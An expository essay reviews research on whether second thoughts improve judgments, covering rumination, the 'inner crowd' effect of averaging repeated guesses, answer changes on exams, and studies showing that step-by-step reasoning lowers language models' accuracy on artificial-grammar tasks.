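Paul Andrews and Anderson Thomson proposed in 2009 that rumination is useful. Their analytical rumination hypothesis holds that depression is a response to complex problems, and that its symptoms keep a person's attention on what caused the problem and how to solve it (summarised in Sevcikova, Maslej and colleagues, 2020, *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis*). Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, for example, has to think about the children, the home and the couple's friends, and a change to one part of the plan changes the others. A person who loses interest in everything else for a month has more time to work through all this. *Measuring the Bright Side of Being Blue* describes the work as finding the cause, deciding which aspects need solving, thinking of possible solutions and weighing their advantages and disadvantages.

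Supporters of the view that rumination helps solve problems point out that people in a depressed mood are more accurate on some complex tasks. But this is evidence about mood, and these people might do better because they are more careful, without ruminating at all. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective* adds that most episodes of depression end without treatment, whereas a fear of heights tends to last until the person does something about it. Depression might end because rumination eventually solves the problem, but it might also end because the problem goes away by itself or because low moods fade.

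The induction experiments count against the hypothesis, because they tested people on social problems and found that rumination made dysphoric people worse at solving them. *Thinking about the consequences* found a similar pattern without telling anyone to ruminate: depressed participants who ruminated more were worse at solving personal problems, while participants who weren't depressed showed no significant link. But the participants who ruminated more were also more depressed, with a correlation of 0.68, so the severity of their depression might explain both the rumination and the poor problem solving.

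Studies that follow people for longer don't favour rumination either. They matter because eight minutes of prompts and an imaginary friend are arguably a poor test of a process that, under the hypothesis, takes weeks and deals with a real crisis. Lyubomirsky and Tkach cite several studies in which people who tended to ruminate, and who weren't depressed at the start, were more likely to have a major depressive episode one to two and a half years later. They also report that ruminators had larger increases in stressful events over a year. These people weren't assigned to ruminate, so those who already had harder problems may have ruminated more because of them.

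Nolen-Hoeksema's theory has also had to change because of the evidence. It was originally about how long depression lasts, but according to *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), rumination predicts who will become depressed more consistently than it predicts duration.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "rumination" for different kinds of thought. The analysis that Andrews and Thomson describe includes looking for solutions, which Lyubomirsky and Tkach's definition of rumination excludes. Questionnaire studies similarly distinguish brooding, in which people passively compare their situation with a standard they haven't met, from reflective pondering, in which they turn inward to solve a problem. Moberly and Watkins found that people who scored high on brooding had worse moods over the week, but those who scored high on reflective pondering did not.

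Watkins and Roberts likewise accept that repeated thought about an unmet goal can be useful if it leads to progress. In their theory, harmful rumination is a habit of thinking abstractly about bad experiences. Watkins earns royalties from a manual for a therapy that targets rumination, and so has a stake in the view that it is harmful. But the experiments with concrete thinking support the narrower claim that some ways of dwelling on a problem are better than others.

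Timing may also matter. UMaine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which Lira Yoon and Jutta Joormann used a film clip to make people sad, then had them either ruminate or distract themselves. The people who distracted themselves straight away were better at finding solutions afterwards, even if they went on to ruminate. Lyubomirsky and Tkach likewise recommend doing something absorbing first, such as a bike ride or a film with friends, and working on the problem only once the mood has lifted.

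## Guessing twice: when the second estimate is worse but the average is better

A second guess can be useful even when it is worse than the first. If the answer is a number, one guess may be too high and the other too low, and their average may be closer to the truth than either. Repair and break rates can't show this, because they depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

Psychologists call the effect the wisdom of the inner crowd, after the wisdom of crowds. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) retells the classic example of the wisdom of crowds. Visitors to an English livestock show in 1906 guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The average of about 800 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

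### Eight questions, asked twice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler published the best-known experiment on the inner crowd in 2008. They asked 428 people eight factual questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States (about 30% at the time). Without warning, they then asked everyone for a second, different guess. They asked 255 people immediately and the other 173 three weeks later.

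The second guesses were less accurate than the first in both groups, so people evidently hadn't looked up the answers in between. Yet the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) give the errors from the original data in *Measuring the crowd within again*. They use the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distances between the guesses and the truth, in percentage points. Averaging the two guesses cut the first guess's error from 555 to 508 (about 8%) when the second guess came immediately, and from 542 to 447 (about 18%) when it came three weeks later. The square root of these errors gives the typical miss, which fell from 23.6 to 22.5 percentage points in the immediate group and from 23.3 to 21.1 in the delayed group, so even the averaged guesses were still far from the truth.

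Asking someone else would have helped more. Vul and Pashler estimated that a second guess was worth 0.11 of a guess from another person if made immediately, and 0.32 if made three weeks later.

### When the average wins

A little algebra explains how a worse guess can help. Let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the two guesses miss on a question, positive if too high and negative if too low. Their average misses by (e₁ + e₂)/2. Squaring this and averaging over the questions gives

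(E₁ + E₂ + 2C)/4

where E₁ and E₂ are the mean squared errors of the two guesses and C is the mean of the product e₁e₂. C is large if the guesses tend to miss on the same side, and negative if they tend to miss on opposite sides. The average beats the first guess when this expression is smaller than E₁, which means

E₂ + 2C < 3E₁

Suppose E₁ is 100 and E₂ is 120, so the second guess has a 20% larger error. The average has a smaller error than the first guess if C is below 90. Its error is 85 when C is 60, but 105 when C is 100, in which case the person would have done better to keep the first guess.

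The average of the two guesses is never worse than the worse one, because its error can't exceed the midpoint between their errors, E₁ and E₂. Whether the average also beats the better guess depends on how alike the errors are.

Steegen and colleagues ran the experiment again with Belgian students, after registering their plan of analysis in advance. They had 471 people guess again at once and 140 after three weeks. Working backwards from the errors in both experiments gives C for each group:

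| Group | First guess | Second guess | Average | C | Average beats first guess if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 | 420 | 514 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 318 | 508 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 | 480 | 576 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 381 | 481 |

Second guesses were again worse than first guesses, and the average was again better than either. But waiting gave no real advantage this time. Compared with the first guess, averaging reduced squared error by 48 points when students guessed again at once and by 50 when they waited three weeks. The table suggests that worse second guesses offset most of the benefit of waiting. The students who waited made errors that were less alike, as in the original experiment, but their second guesses were 14% worse than their first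 ones, compared with 4% for the students who guessed again at once.

The effect is also small enough to be missed in a single study. Steegen and colleagues mention an unpublished attempt with 201 people in which the error was 463 for the first guess and 452 for the average of the two, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The error that both guesses share

Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from one guess to the next. Suppose someone's guesses are too high by b, plus or minus a random slip with variance σ². Each guess then has a mean squared error of b² + σ², and the average of two has b² + σ²/2. If b is 8 and σ² is 36, one guess has an error of 100, the average of two has 82, and the average of ten has 67.6. More guesses can't bring the error below b², which is 64. The constant b is a shared error, meaning a mistake that recurs in every guess, and in this example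 its square equals C.

Van Dolder and van den Assem measured the size of the shared part using three contests run by a Dutch casino chain. During the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess how many small objects filled a giant plastic champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. The contests drew almost 1.2 million guesses, and each year about 60,000 people guessed more than once. Guesses of large numbers are skewed by a few enormous ones, so the researchers divided each guess by the true number and took the logarithm before computing errors.

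| Year | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.47 |
| 2014 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.50 |
| 2015 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 2.96 |

Here the second guesses were better than the first, unlike in the laboratory. The players could talk to one another and could think about the problem between visits, so some may have learned something. The average was still more accurate than either guess in every year.

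To find the limit on what one person can contribute, the researchers split each error into a part μ that the whole population shares, a part that is constant for one person but differs between people (with variance τ²), and a random slip (with variance σ²). The average of t guesses from one person has the expected squared error

μ² + τ² + σ²/t

and the average of one guess each from T people has

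μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

As t grows without limit, the first expression falls to μ² + τ². The second reaches the same value when T equals 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data, people's constant errors varied about twice as much as their random errors, so T is about 1.5. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person is therefore about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.5 people. This calculation randomizes the order of each person's guesses to remove the effect of learning. In the original order, the limit was between 1.6 and 2.1 people.

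Waiting did help these players. When they entered two guesses at the same time, the errors correlated above 0.8, and averaging reduced the squared error by 16–18% compared with a typical single guess. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction was about 30%. This dataset is far larger than that of either laboratory experiment, but the players chose when to come back, and those who waited may have differed in other ways. The researchers estimate that even with unlimited waits, one person's guesses would be worth slightly less than two people's.

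A crowd can share an error too. In 2015 the glass held 22,186 casino chips, but the players' typical guess (the geometric mean, which suits lopsided data) was 41,278.

### Arguing against the first guess

If both guesses contain the same mistake, one remedy is to make the second guess deliberately different. Herzog and Hertwig, in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), call their version dialectical bootstrapping. People assume their first guess is wrong, think of possible reasons, consider whether those reasons would make it too high or too low, and then guess again. The second guess doesn't have to be better than the first, but it has to be wrong for a different reason and not by too much.

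Herzog and Hertwig work out how wrong a second guess can be and still help when averaged with the first. Suppose the true answer is 100 and the first guess is 110. Any second guess between 70 and 110 makes the average more accurate than the first guess. A second guess of 80, for instance, is twice as far off as the first, but the average is 95. In general, a second guess helps if it is closer to the truth than the first, or if it falls on the other side of the truth and misses by less than three times as much.

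In a test of the method, 101 students in Basel dated 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. About half then followed the instructions for arguing against their first guess, and the others simply guessed again.

| What the first guess was averaged with | Reduction in error | Guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second guess | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| A second guess after arguing against the first | 4.1% | 13.6% |
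| Another student's guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Arguing against oneself thus reduced the error a little over half as much as asking someone else did, but about a quarter of the students who tried it ended up with a less accurate average. All the students who tried it also had an incentive to guess more boldly, because their chance of a prize depended on the better of their two guesses. When Herzog and Hertwig gave a new group the same incentive without telling them to argue against themselves, averaging reduced the error by only 0.7%, so the incentive explains little of the gain.

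The gain from simply guessing again is much smaller here than in Vul and Pashler's experiment, partly because Herzog and Hertwig measured the distance from the truth instead of its square. Squaring gives large misses much more weight, and averaging is especially good at preventing those.

In a larger experiment, Herzog and Hertwig, in *Think Twice and Then* (2014), gave 285 students 20 questions with percentages as answers, including Vul and Pashler's eight. One group simply guessed again. Another argued against its first guess before making the second. A third did this too, but had also thought of possible objections before entering its first guess. Finally, all the students saw their two guesses and gave a third and last answer. The average distances from the truth, in percentage points, were:

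| Group | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed again | 18.70 | 19.88 | 18.64 | 18.93 |
| Argued against the first guess | 18.51 | 19.56 | 18.16 | 18.34 |
| Considered objections both times | 16.98 | 17.97 | 16.64 | 17.19 |

The second guess was about a point worse than the first in every group. For the students who simply guessed again, averaging made no real difference. For those who argued against themselves, it cut the error by about 2%, a smaller gain than in 2009 but probably a real one.

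The students gave their final answers with both earlier guesses in view, so these answers are the closest thing in this experiment to a considered judgment. They were slightly less accurate than the plain average of the two guesses in all three groups. When students chose one of their guesses or gave a number outside the range of the two, only 42% of them did better than they would have by averaging.

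The third group's first guesses give more reason to think that longer thought helps. These students made a guess without entering it, thought of reasons it might be wrong, and then entered their best estimate. Their entries were about 1.6 points more accurate than the other groups' first guesses. Thinking of objections therefore improved the answer itself when students could use the objections to settle on a best estimate. When students had to assume that an answer they had already given was wrong and produce an alternative, thinking of objections made the new answer worse but the average of the two answers better.

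### Resampling or choosing a direction

Vul and Pashler took their result as evidence that people have a range of plausible answers in mind and draw each guess from it. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, call this resampling and point out that people might instead start from their first guess and decide which way to move it.

Gaertig and Simmons illustrate the difference between resampling and choosing a direction with Sally, who is estimating a figure that is really 55%. Her guesses vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and her first is 62. If she resamples, her second guess will probably be below 62, because most of her possible guesses are. If she starts from 62 and has no idea which way to go, she is as likely to move up as down, and when she moves down she may go too far. They put the probability that the average beats the first guess at 0.64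 for resampling and 0.44 for choosing a direction. Averaging over every first guess Sally might have made gives similar figures, 0.65 and 0.42. For a first guess of exactly 62, the probabilities are higher, about 0.74 and 0.50, but resampling still leads by a similar margin.

Choosing a direction would work better if people could tell whether their first guess was too high or too low. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in nine studies with 8,465 participants. In most of them, people estimated what percentage of survey respondents had some preference or habit, such as preferring politics to sports. They then saw their guess again and had to give a different one. Before giving the second guess, half of them had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than their first.

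That question usually made averaging less likely to help. In the first five studies, the average beat the first guess in 47–55% of cases when people simply guessed again, and in 46–50% when they had to choose a direction first. The drop was statistically significant in three of the five. People who chose a direction were more likely to move further from the middle of the scale. In a study of basketball predictions, for example, 44% of their second guesses were more extreme than the first, compared with 30% for people who simply guessed again. Most of the true answers were near the middle, and about three-quarters of the first guesses were already too extreme, so moving further out often took people further from the truth.

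If the explanation is right, the question should help when the truth is extreme. Gaertig and Simmons therefore added items such as the percentage of respondents who had tried bungee jumping (5%) or had a television (95%). On these items, choosing a direction raised the share of cases in which the average was closer to the truth than the first estimate from 53.1% to 57.9%. On the moderate items in the same study, it lowered that share from 50.9% to 47.9%.

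Another possible explanation is that the question keeps the second guess close to the first, leaving less error for averaging to cancel. A further study makes this unlikely. It asked some people whether the true figure was above or below 50%, instead of above or below their own guess. Their two guesses were also closer together than those of people who were asked nothing, yet averaging helped just as often.

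These percentages measure how often the average was closer to the truth, not by how much, so they can't be compared directly with the squared errors in the other experiments. They are also less favourable to the inner crowd than earlier results. In two of the nine studies, the average was closer less than half the time even when people weren't asked the question about direction. Among people who simply guessed again, first guesses were significantly more accurate than second guesses in five studies and significantly less accurate in one. If people only resampled, both guesses would be equally accurate, so some people probably choose a direction unprompted.

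Herzog and Hertwig's instructions also ask whether the first guess was too high or too low, yet the instructions as a whole helped. Gaertig and Simmons found the conflict surprising. One difference is that Herzog and Hertwig's students first looked for reasons they might be wrong, which could bring in knowledge the first guess had missed, and they didn't have to write down a direction. Dates also have no obvious midpoint like 50%, and Gaertig and Simmons say it is hard to predict what their own question would do in such cases. None of these experiments tested the parts of the instructions separately on the same questions, so the conflict remains unexplained.

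### The later guess and the average as training targets

Training a system on its own later judgments can make it worse if the target is the second guess, but better if the target is the average of both guesses. If a system started with the errors of Vul and Pashler's first group, learning to match its second guesses exactly would raise its error from 555 to 638, while learning to match the averages would lower it to 508.

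The training method can also do some of the averaging. If developers train a system to output one number and penalise its squared distance from many second guesses at the same question, the best number it can learn is their mean, and the random errors cancel out. A language model trained to imitate sampled answers learns their whole spread instead, so a single answer from it can be as erratic as the answers it was trained on.

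Repeating the process adds little. In the earlier example, guesses were 8 too high on average, and a single guess had a mean squared error of 100. Perfect training on the average of many guesses would reduce that error to 64. Every guess would then be the same and still 8 too high, so another round would not help unless later guesses drew on something new, as Herzog and Hertwig's instructions are meant to ensure.

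Averaging has the same limit in language models. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for eight estimates, 30 times each. Averaging usually made a model more accurate. When Gemini estimated how many units of blood are donated per day, averaging cut its error from 17% to 1%. But when the models predicted an online retailer's average share price from past prices, Claude's error was 22.55% both before and after averaging. Its answers clustered around $145, and the true figure was $184.63. Since averaging didn't reduce the error at all, all 30 answers must have been too low.

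Brenne and Meske also pooled ten answers from each model. Averaging generally removed more error from the pooled answers than from a single model's answers, as we would expect if different models make different mistakes. The pooled average was the most accurate estimate on three of the eight tasks, including the share price that Claude had underestimated. On the other five, at least one model did better alone. For the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, the pooled estimate was off by 72%, compared with 41% for Claude's own average, because the other two models' estimates were much too high. Voting over a model's samples, the equivalent of averaging for questions with a single right answer, is also vulnerable to shared errors.

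## Second looks that help: exam answers and timed estimates

Researchers have repeatedly found since the 1920s that the changes people make when reviewing a multiple-choice exam usually raise their scores. Exams are better evidence than the jam and poster studies because answers can be checked against a key and each person's first answer is on record. But examinees choose which answers to change, so the results only show the effect of the changes they chose to make.

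### Changed answers in a licensing exam

In *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019) studied 27,830 people taking one of the exams doctors must pass to practise in the United States. The exam had eight one-hour blocks of 40 to 45 questions, and examinees could return to earlier questions within a block. The researchers analysed the fourth block and then the eighth, which gave almost the same figures. They counted a change only if the examinee had moved on to another question and come back, which excluded typing errors fixed on the spot.

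In the fourth block, 68% of examinees changed at least one answer. Of these 18,936 people, 44.7% raised their score, 27.8% lowered it and the rest ended where they started. The average examinee went back to 16 questions but changed the answers to only 1.4 of them:

| Type of change | Changes per examinee | Average time spent reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 0.59 | 44.0 seconds |
| Right to wrong | 0.40 | 46.4 seconds |
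| Wrong to wrong | 0.38 | 50.4 seconds |
| Right to right, by way of a wrong answer | 0.03 | 58.2 seconds |

The net gain is 0.19 questions per block, or about 0.4% of the questions. Ouyang and colleagues call this modest and say it made no important difference to most people's results.

The strongest examinees gained the most from changing answers. They averaged 0.63 changes from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, while people who failed the exam averaged 0.51 and 0.40. The strongest examinees started with more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they must have had both a lower break rate and a higher repair rate. A high starting score therefore didn't make second looks harmful in this exam.

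Other exams show a similar pattern. *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review* (Procop, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 75 studies in which 57% of answer changes went from wrong to right and 21% from right to wrong.

*Answer Changing Behaviors and Performance* (Crabtree, Thompson and Robertson, 2024) seems to conflict with this. It found that when 158 first-year medical students took an anatomy exam, a change was more likely to have a negative outcome. The conflict may come partly from how changes are counted. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower the student's score, but if it counts as negative, then most changes in the licensing exam were negative too, since 0.78 of the 1.4 ended on a wrong answer.

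Procop and colleagues report that the anatomy students also took much longer over their bad changes. A single change from wrong to right took 45 seconds on average, and one from right to wrong took just over two minutes. Long hesitation may mean that the student doesn't know the answer. In the licensing exam, though, the gap was only 2.4 seconds, too small to help anyone decide whether to change an answer.

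### The first instinct fallacy

Students often hear that they should stick with their first answer. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, argue that this advice persists because people remember their bad changes better than their good ones. Changing a right answer to a wrong one leads to more "if only" thoughts than failing to correct a wrong answer, although both lose the same mark.

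Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues describe the experiments in an article for New York University's business school. They first checked the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students for signs of changed answers. Of the 3,291 changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from wrong to wrong. The students still believed that changing answers would hurt them.

The researchers then gave people part of a college or graduate admissions test and let them mark two answers when they were unsure, noting which had been their first instinct. Sticking with the first instinct was more likely to be wrong than switching, but people remembered the opposite. In a mock game show, the researchers arranged for a contestant who kept switching answers and one who kept sticking to get the same number right. The people watching were still more frustrated by the switcher and remembered switching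 as the worse strategy.

So people can misjudge their second thoughts in either direction. Ruminators overrate theirs, while exam takers blame them for losses that their gains outweigh.

### Confidence as a guide to revision

Students who follow a rule such as "always switch" or "never switch" ignore what they know about each question. Justin Couchman, a psychologist at Albright College, tested whether students could do better by writing down how sure they were. In the first of two studies, students taking a real psychology exam marked each answer as "known" or a "guess" and noted whether they had revised it. In the second, students rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

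Couchman and colleagues (2015), in *The instinct fallacy*, found that both revised and kept answers were right more often than wrong. Both can be true because students revised different questions from the ones they left alone. Their confidence in each answer predicted whether keeping or revising it would work. Richmond's *The First Instinct Fallacy* adds that students who kept an answer they had marked as known were usually right, while those who kept a guess were usually wrong. Revised guesses were right more often than kept ones.

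Students need to record their judgment of each answer when they give it. In PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam?* (2015), Couchman reports that students judged their performance on individual questions well but were poor at estimating their overall performance after the exam. Most still believed that their first answers had been better than their revisions, even though their own answer sheets showed otherwise.

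These findings don't mean that students should have changed all their guesses. Suppose a student guesses on questions with four options and gets 45% right. Although most of the guesses are wrong, if the student swaps each one for one of the other three options at random, only about 18% of the new answers will be right. Switching helps only if the new answer is more likely to be right than the old one, so a student with no better answer in mind should keep the guess.

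None of the exam records show what would happen if everyone had to revise more. Examinees changed about 3% of their answers, presumably the ones where they had remembered something or spotted a misreading. Ouyang and colleagues say the gains may exist only because people change an answer when they are fairly sure the change will help. When Vul and Pashler made people give a second, different number for every question, the second guesses were worse.

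Selection does less to weaken the case for bootstrapping from later judgments, because a model can also keep some of its first answers, and its later judgments would include those. But the model has to be able to tell which answers to change, as Couchman's students apparently could.

### Second looks that people did not choose

A few experiments have tried to influence students' choices about changing answers. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007) told 41 of 79 medical students in Munich, chosen at random, that changing an answer once is statistically beneficial when in doubt. These students changed 4.8 answers on average and gained 1.8 points from the changes, while the others changed 3.3 and gained 0.9. With so few students, the difference in points could be due to chance. Still, the extra changes don't appear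 to have hurt their scores, as they might have if the uninstructed students had already made every change worth making.

Changing an answer more than once brought little further benefit. The few students who did so gained an average of 0.11 points from the additional changes, most of which replaced one wrong answer with another. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the students were mainly guessing by then.

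Hardy, Kostal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Bubble*, had 105 students read part of a geology textbook and answer eight questions. After a five-minute break, all the students saw each question again with their first answer and had to keep or change it. They changed only 46 of 840 answers: 23 from wrong to right, 8 from right to wrong and 15 from one wrong answer to another.

About 67% of the first answers were right, so we can estimate that the students repaired about 8% of their errors and broke about 1.4% of their right answers. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and at those rates a second look would raise accuracy in any group that started below about 85%. The low break rate seems to have depended on confidence. Each additional point on a five-point confidence scale nearly doubled the odds that a first answer was right and cut the odds of changing it by 45%.

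About half of these students also had to write out their reasons during the second look. They spent nearly seven times as long per question, but Hardy and colleagues detected neither an improvement in accuracy nor harm like that in the jam experiment. A second experiment with 298 students also showed no clear effect of writing reasons.

The size of the gain also depends on how people produced their first answers. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) randomly assigned 3,667 people in the UK to different ways of answering five questions with a tempting wrong answer. One question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost £1.10 and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 pence, but the right answer is 5. One group had to answer within five seconds and then reconsider for at least ten seconds.

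This group averaged 1.65 right answers out of five at first and 2.12 on the second look. But people who answered just once with no time limit averaged 2.24, so the second look did no more than make up for rushing. Making other people wait 10 or 20 seconds before they could answer had no detectable effect. A short course on common reasoning errors raised the average to about 3.2, because it taught people something they could use on the questions instead of just giving them more time.

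Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used a similar method with political headlines. About 600 people had seven seconds to judge whether each headline was accurate, while holding a pattern of dots in memory. They then judged it again with no time limit or dots. On the second look they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. They still believed headlines that suited their politics more than headlines that didn't, but by the same margin as before, although some psychologists had predicted that people would use the extra thought to defend their own party.

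However, giving a quick answer first may have held people back. In an earlier test with politically neutral headlines, people who judged each headline once, at their own pace, told true from false better than people who gave a rushed answer and then revised it.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, wanted to train programs to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. They give the example of a student choosing video lectures. A lecture may seem useful for the first thirty seconds but turn out to be full of errors when someone checks its sources. If each check takes five hours, collecting millions of such verdicts is impractical, so the researchers hoped to combine a few slow judgments with many quick ones.

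*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, one of the two organisations behind the project, connects this to iterated distillation and amplification. In the first rounds, when amplification adds little, training a fast model to match the amplified answer is much like training it to predict a person's slow judgment.

The team collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people, most of them volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. One task used Fermi estimation, which means working out rough quantities from what you already know. People gave the probability that a statement was true, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other task, they judged claims by politicians and journalists that professional fact-checkers had already ruled on, and they could search the web.

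Everyone gave three answers to each question:

| Task | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi estimates | 15 seconds | 60 more seconds | 180 more seconds |
| Political claims | 30 seconds | 90 more seconds | 360 more seconds |

People could move on early, so some "slow" judgments took less than half a minute. Many first answers were close to 50% and moved towards 0% or 100% with time. Confident first answers were less likely to change. The slow judgments were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but the difference was smaller than Evans and colleagues had expected.

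The programs then predicted slow judgments that the researchers had held back. Their score was the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower was better. In one version, the training data included all the remaining slow judgments. In another, the researchers hid about 97% of them, leaving mostly fast judgments.

| Prediction method | Political claims, all slow judgments | Political claims, few slow judgments | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, few slow judgments |
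|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Matrix factorisation, as in film recommendations | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Neural network (the better of two) | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Typical human answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
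| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

On Fermi questions, the best method had 29% less error than always predicting 50%, but on political claims it had only 10% less. Quick judgments could partly replace slow ones, since error was still 19% and 7% lower, respectively, when the researchers hid nearly all the slow judgments. But we can learn little from these figures about how well someone's own quick guess predicts their slow answer, because the researchers usually removed that guess from the training data too.

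The regression did well without using the question's wording or the person's identity. It relied on other people's answers, so it would be no use on a question nobody had answered yet.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea, and not only because fast and slow judgments differed so little. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, partly because half the participants answered five questions or fewer. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally skilled, which left little for a program to learn about individuals. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the programs to learn to recognise a hard question from its wording.

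The researchers recommend collecting far more data, mostly quick judgments, on tasks where each extra bit of work improves the answer a little. They also tried language models, but struggled to train them on so few examples. Current models would probably recognise hard questions much better, but that wouldn't make people's slow judgments more accurate.

### Why knowing the truth was a poor prediction

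The last row of the table shows a hypothetical program that always gives the correct answer. It predicted people's slow judgments much worse than a program that always answered 50%, because it assigned more confidence to the correct answers than people usually did.

Let x be the probability that someone puts on the correct answer. If we predict that x is 100%, the squared error is (1 − x)². If we predict 50%, it is (x − 0.5)². When the person says 65%, these errors are about 0.12 and 0.02. Predicting 100% gives the smaller error only when x is above 75%.

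Subtracting the first error from the second leaves x − 0.75, so the table also shows how much probability people put on the correct answer on average. For Fermi questions, it is

0.75 + 0.138 − 0.216 = 0.672

or about 67%, and the same calculation gives about 65% for political claims. A program that knew the truth and toned it down to the typical human answer had about half the error of the fully confident one.

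The quantity (1 − x)² is also the person's own squared error, so the last row gives the error of the slow judgments, which is 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on political claims. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. People judging political claims barely beat that, even with up to eight minutes and a search engine. Squared error weights confident mistakes heavily, so a few of them can cancel out many good answers.

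Training a model to match these slow judgments would thus penalise it for giving better-informed answers than the people whose judgments it was trained on. Even a model trained on the average of many people's answers would reproduce the mistakes and doubts that most of them shared. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. It should reproduce jurors' mistakes if it is used to predict their verdict, but not if it is used to advise on whether the defendant is guilty.

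## Step-by-step reasoning on tasks where thinking hurts people

When a language model learns from its own later judgments, those judgments usually come from written reasoning. This reasoning helps most with mathematics and symbolic problems, but it makes answers worse on some other tasks. To find out which, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six kinds of task from psychology on which putting thoughts into words harms people's performance. They gave language models versions of each, asking either for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning clearly made the models' answers worse on three of the six.

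### Artificial grammars

People can learn a pattern without being able to describe it, which psychologists call implicit learning. In the standard experiment, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They do better than chance but can't explain how. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people who had to put their thinking into words judged the strings less accurately, though not every similar study finds this harm.

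The hidden rules form an artificial grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street. A string is valid if it spells a route from the entrance to the exit. Liu and colleagues generated 100 such maps with six junctions each. For each map, a model saw 15 valid strings and had to classify 44 new ones, half of them valid and half made invalid by changing one letter. Guessing would score 50% on the resulting 4,400 questions.

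| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet escaped, and its small gain could be due to chance.

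The largest gap in the study is between two different models. On a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o answering directly got 94.0% right, while o1-preview, an OpenAI model that always reasons before it answers, got 57.7%. Other differences between the models could explain some of that gap. But GPT-4o got only 62.5% when it reasoned first on 440 questions, apparently the same ones, since its direct score on them was also 94.0%. So most of the gap appears even within the same model. GPT-4o lost at least 31.5 of every 94 right answers by reasoning, a break rate of at least a third. Training it to give its reasoned answers immediately would have made it much worse at this task.

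In one of its reasoning traces, GPT-4o rejected the valid string DGBDQC for having six letters. It wrote that all the example strings had seven, but nine of the 15 had only five or six. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues suggest that putting such patterns into words pushes people towards a definite solution, and the same seems to have happened to the model.

Reasoning still lowered accuracy on simpler grammars. With four junctions, accuracy was 83.7% for direct answers and 66.5% after reasoning. Both reached 100% only with three junctions. Better instructions didn't help much either. When the prompt told GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a sensible strategy for these strings, it still scored only 68.4% after reasoning.

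### Faces and verbal overshadowing

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight similar faces. Of those who had described the face, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

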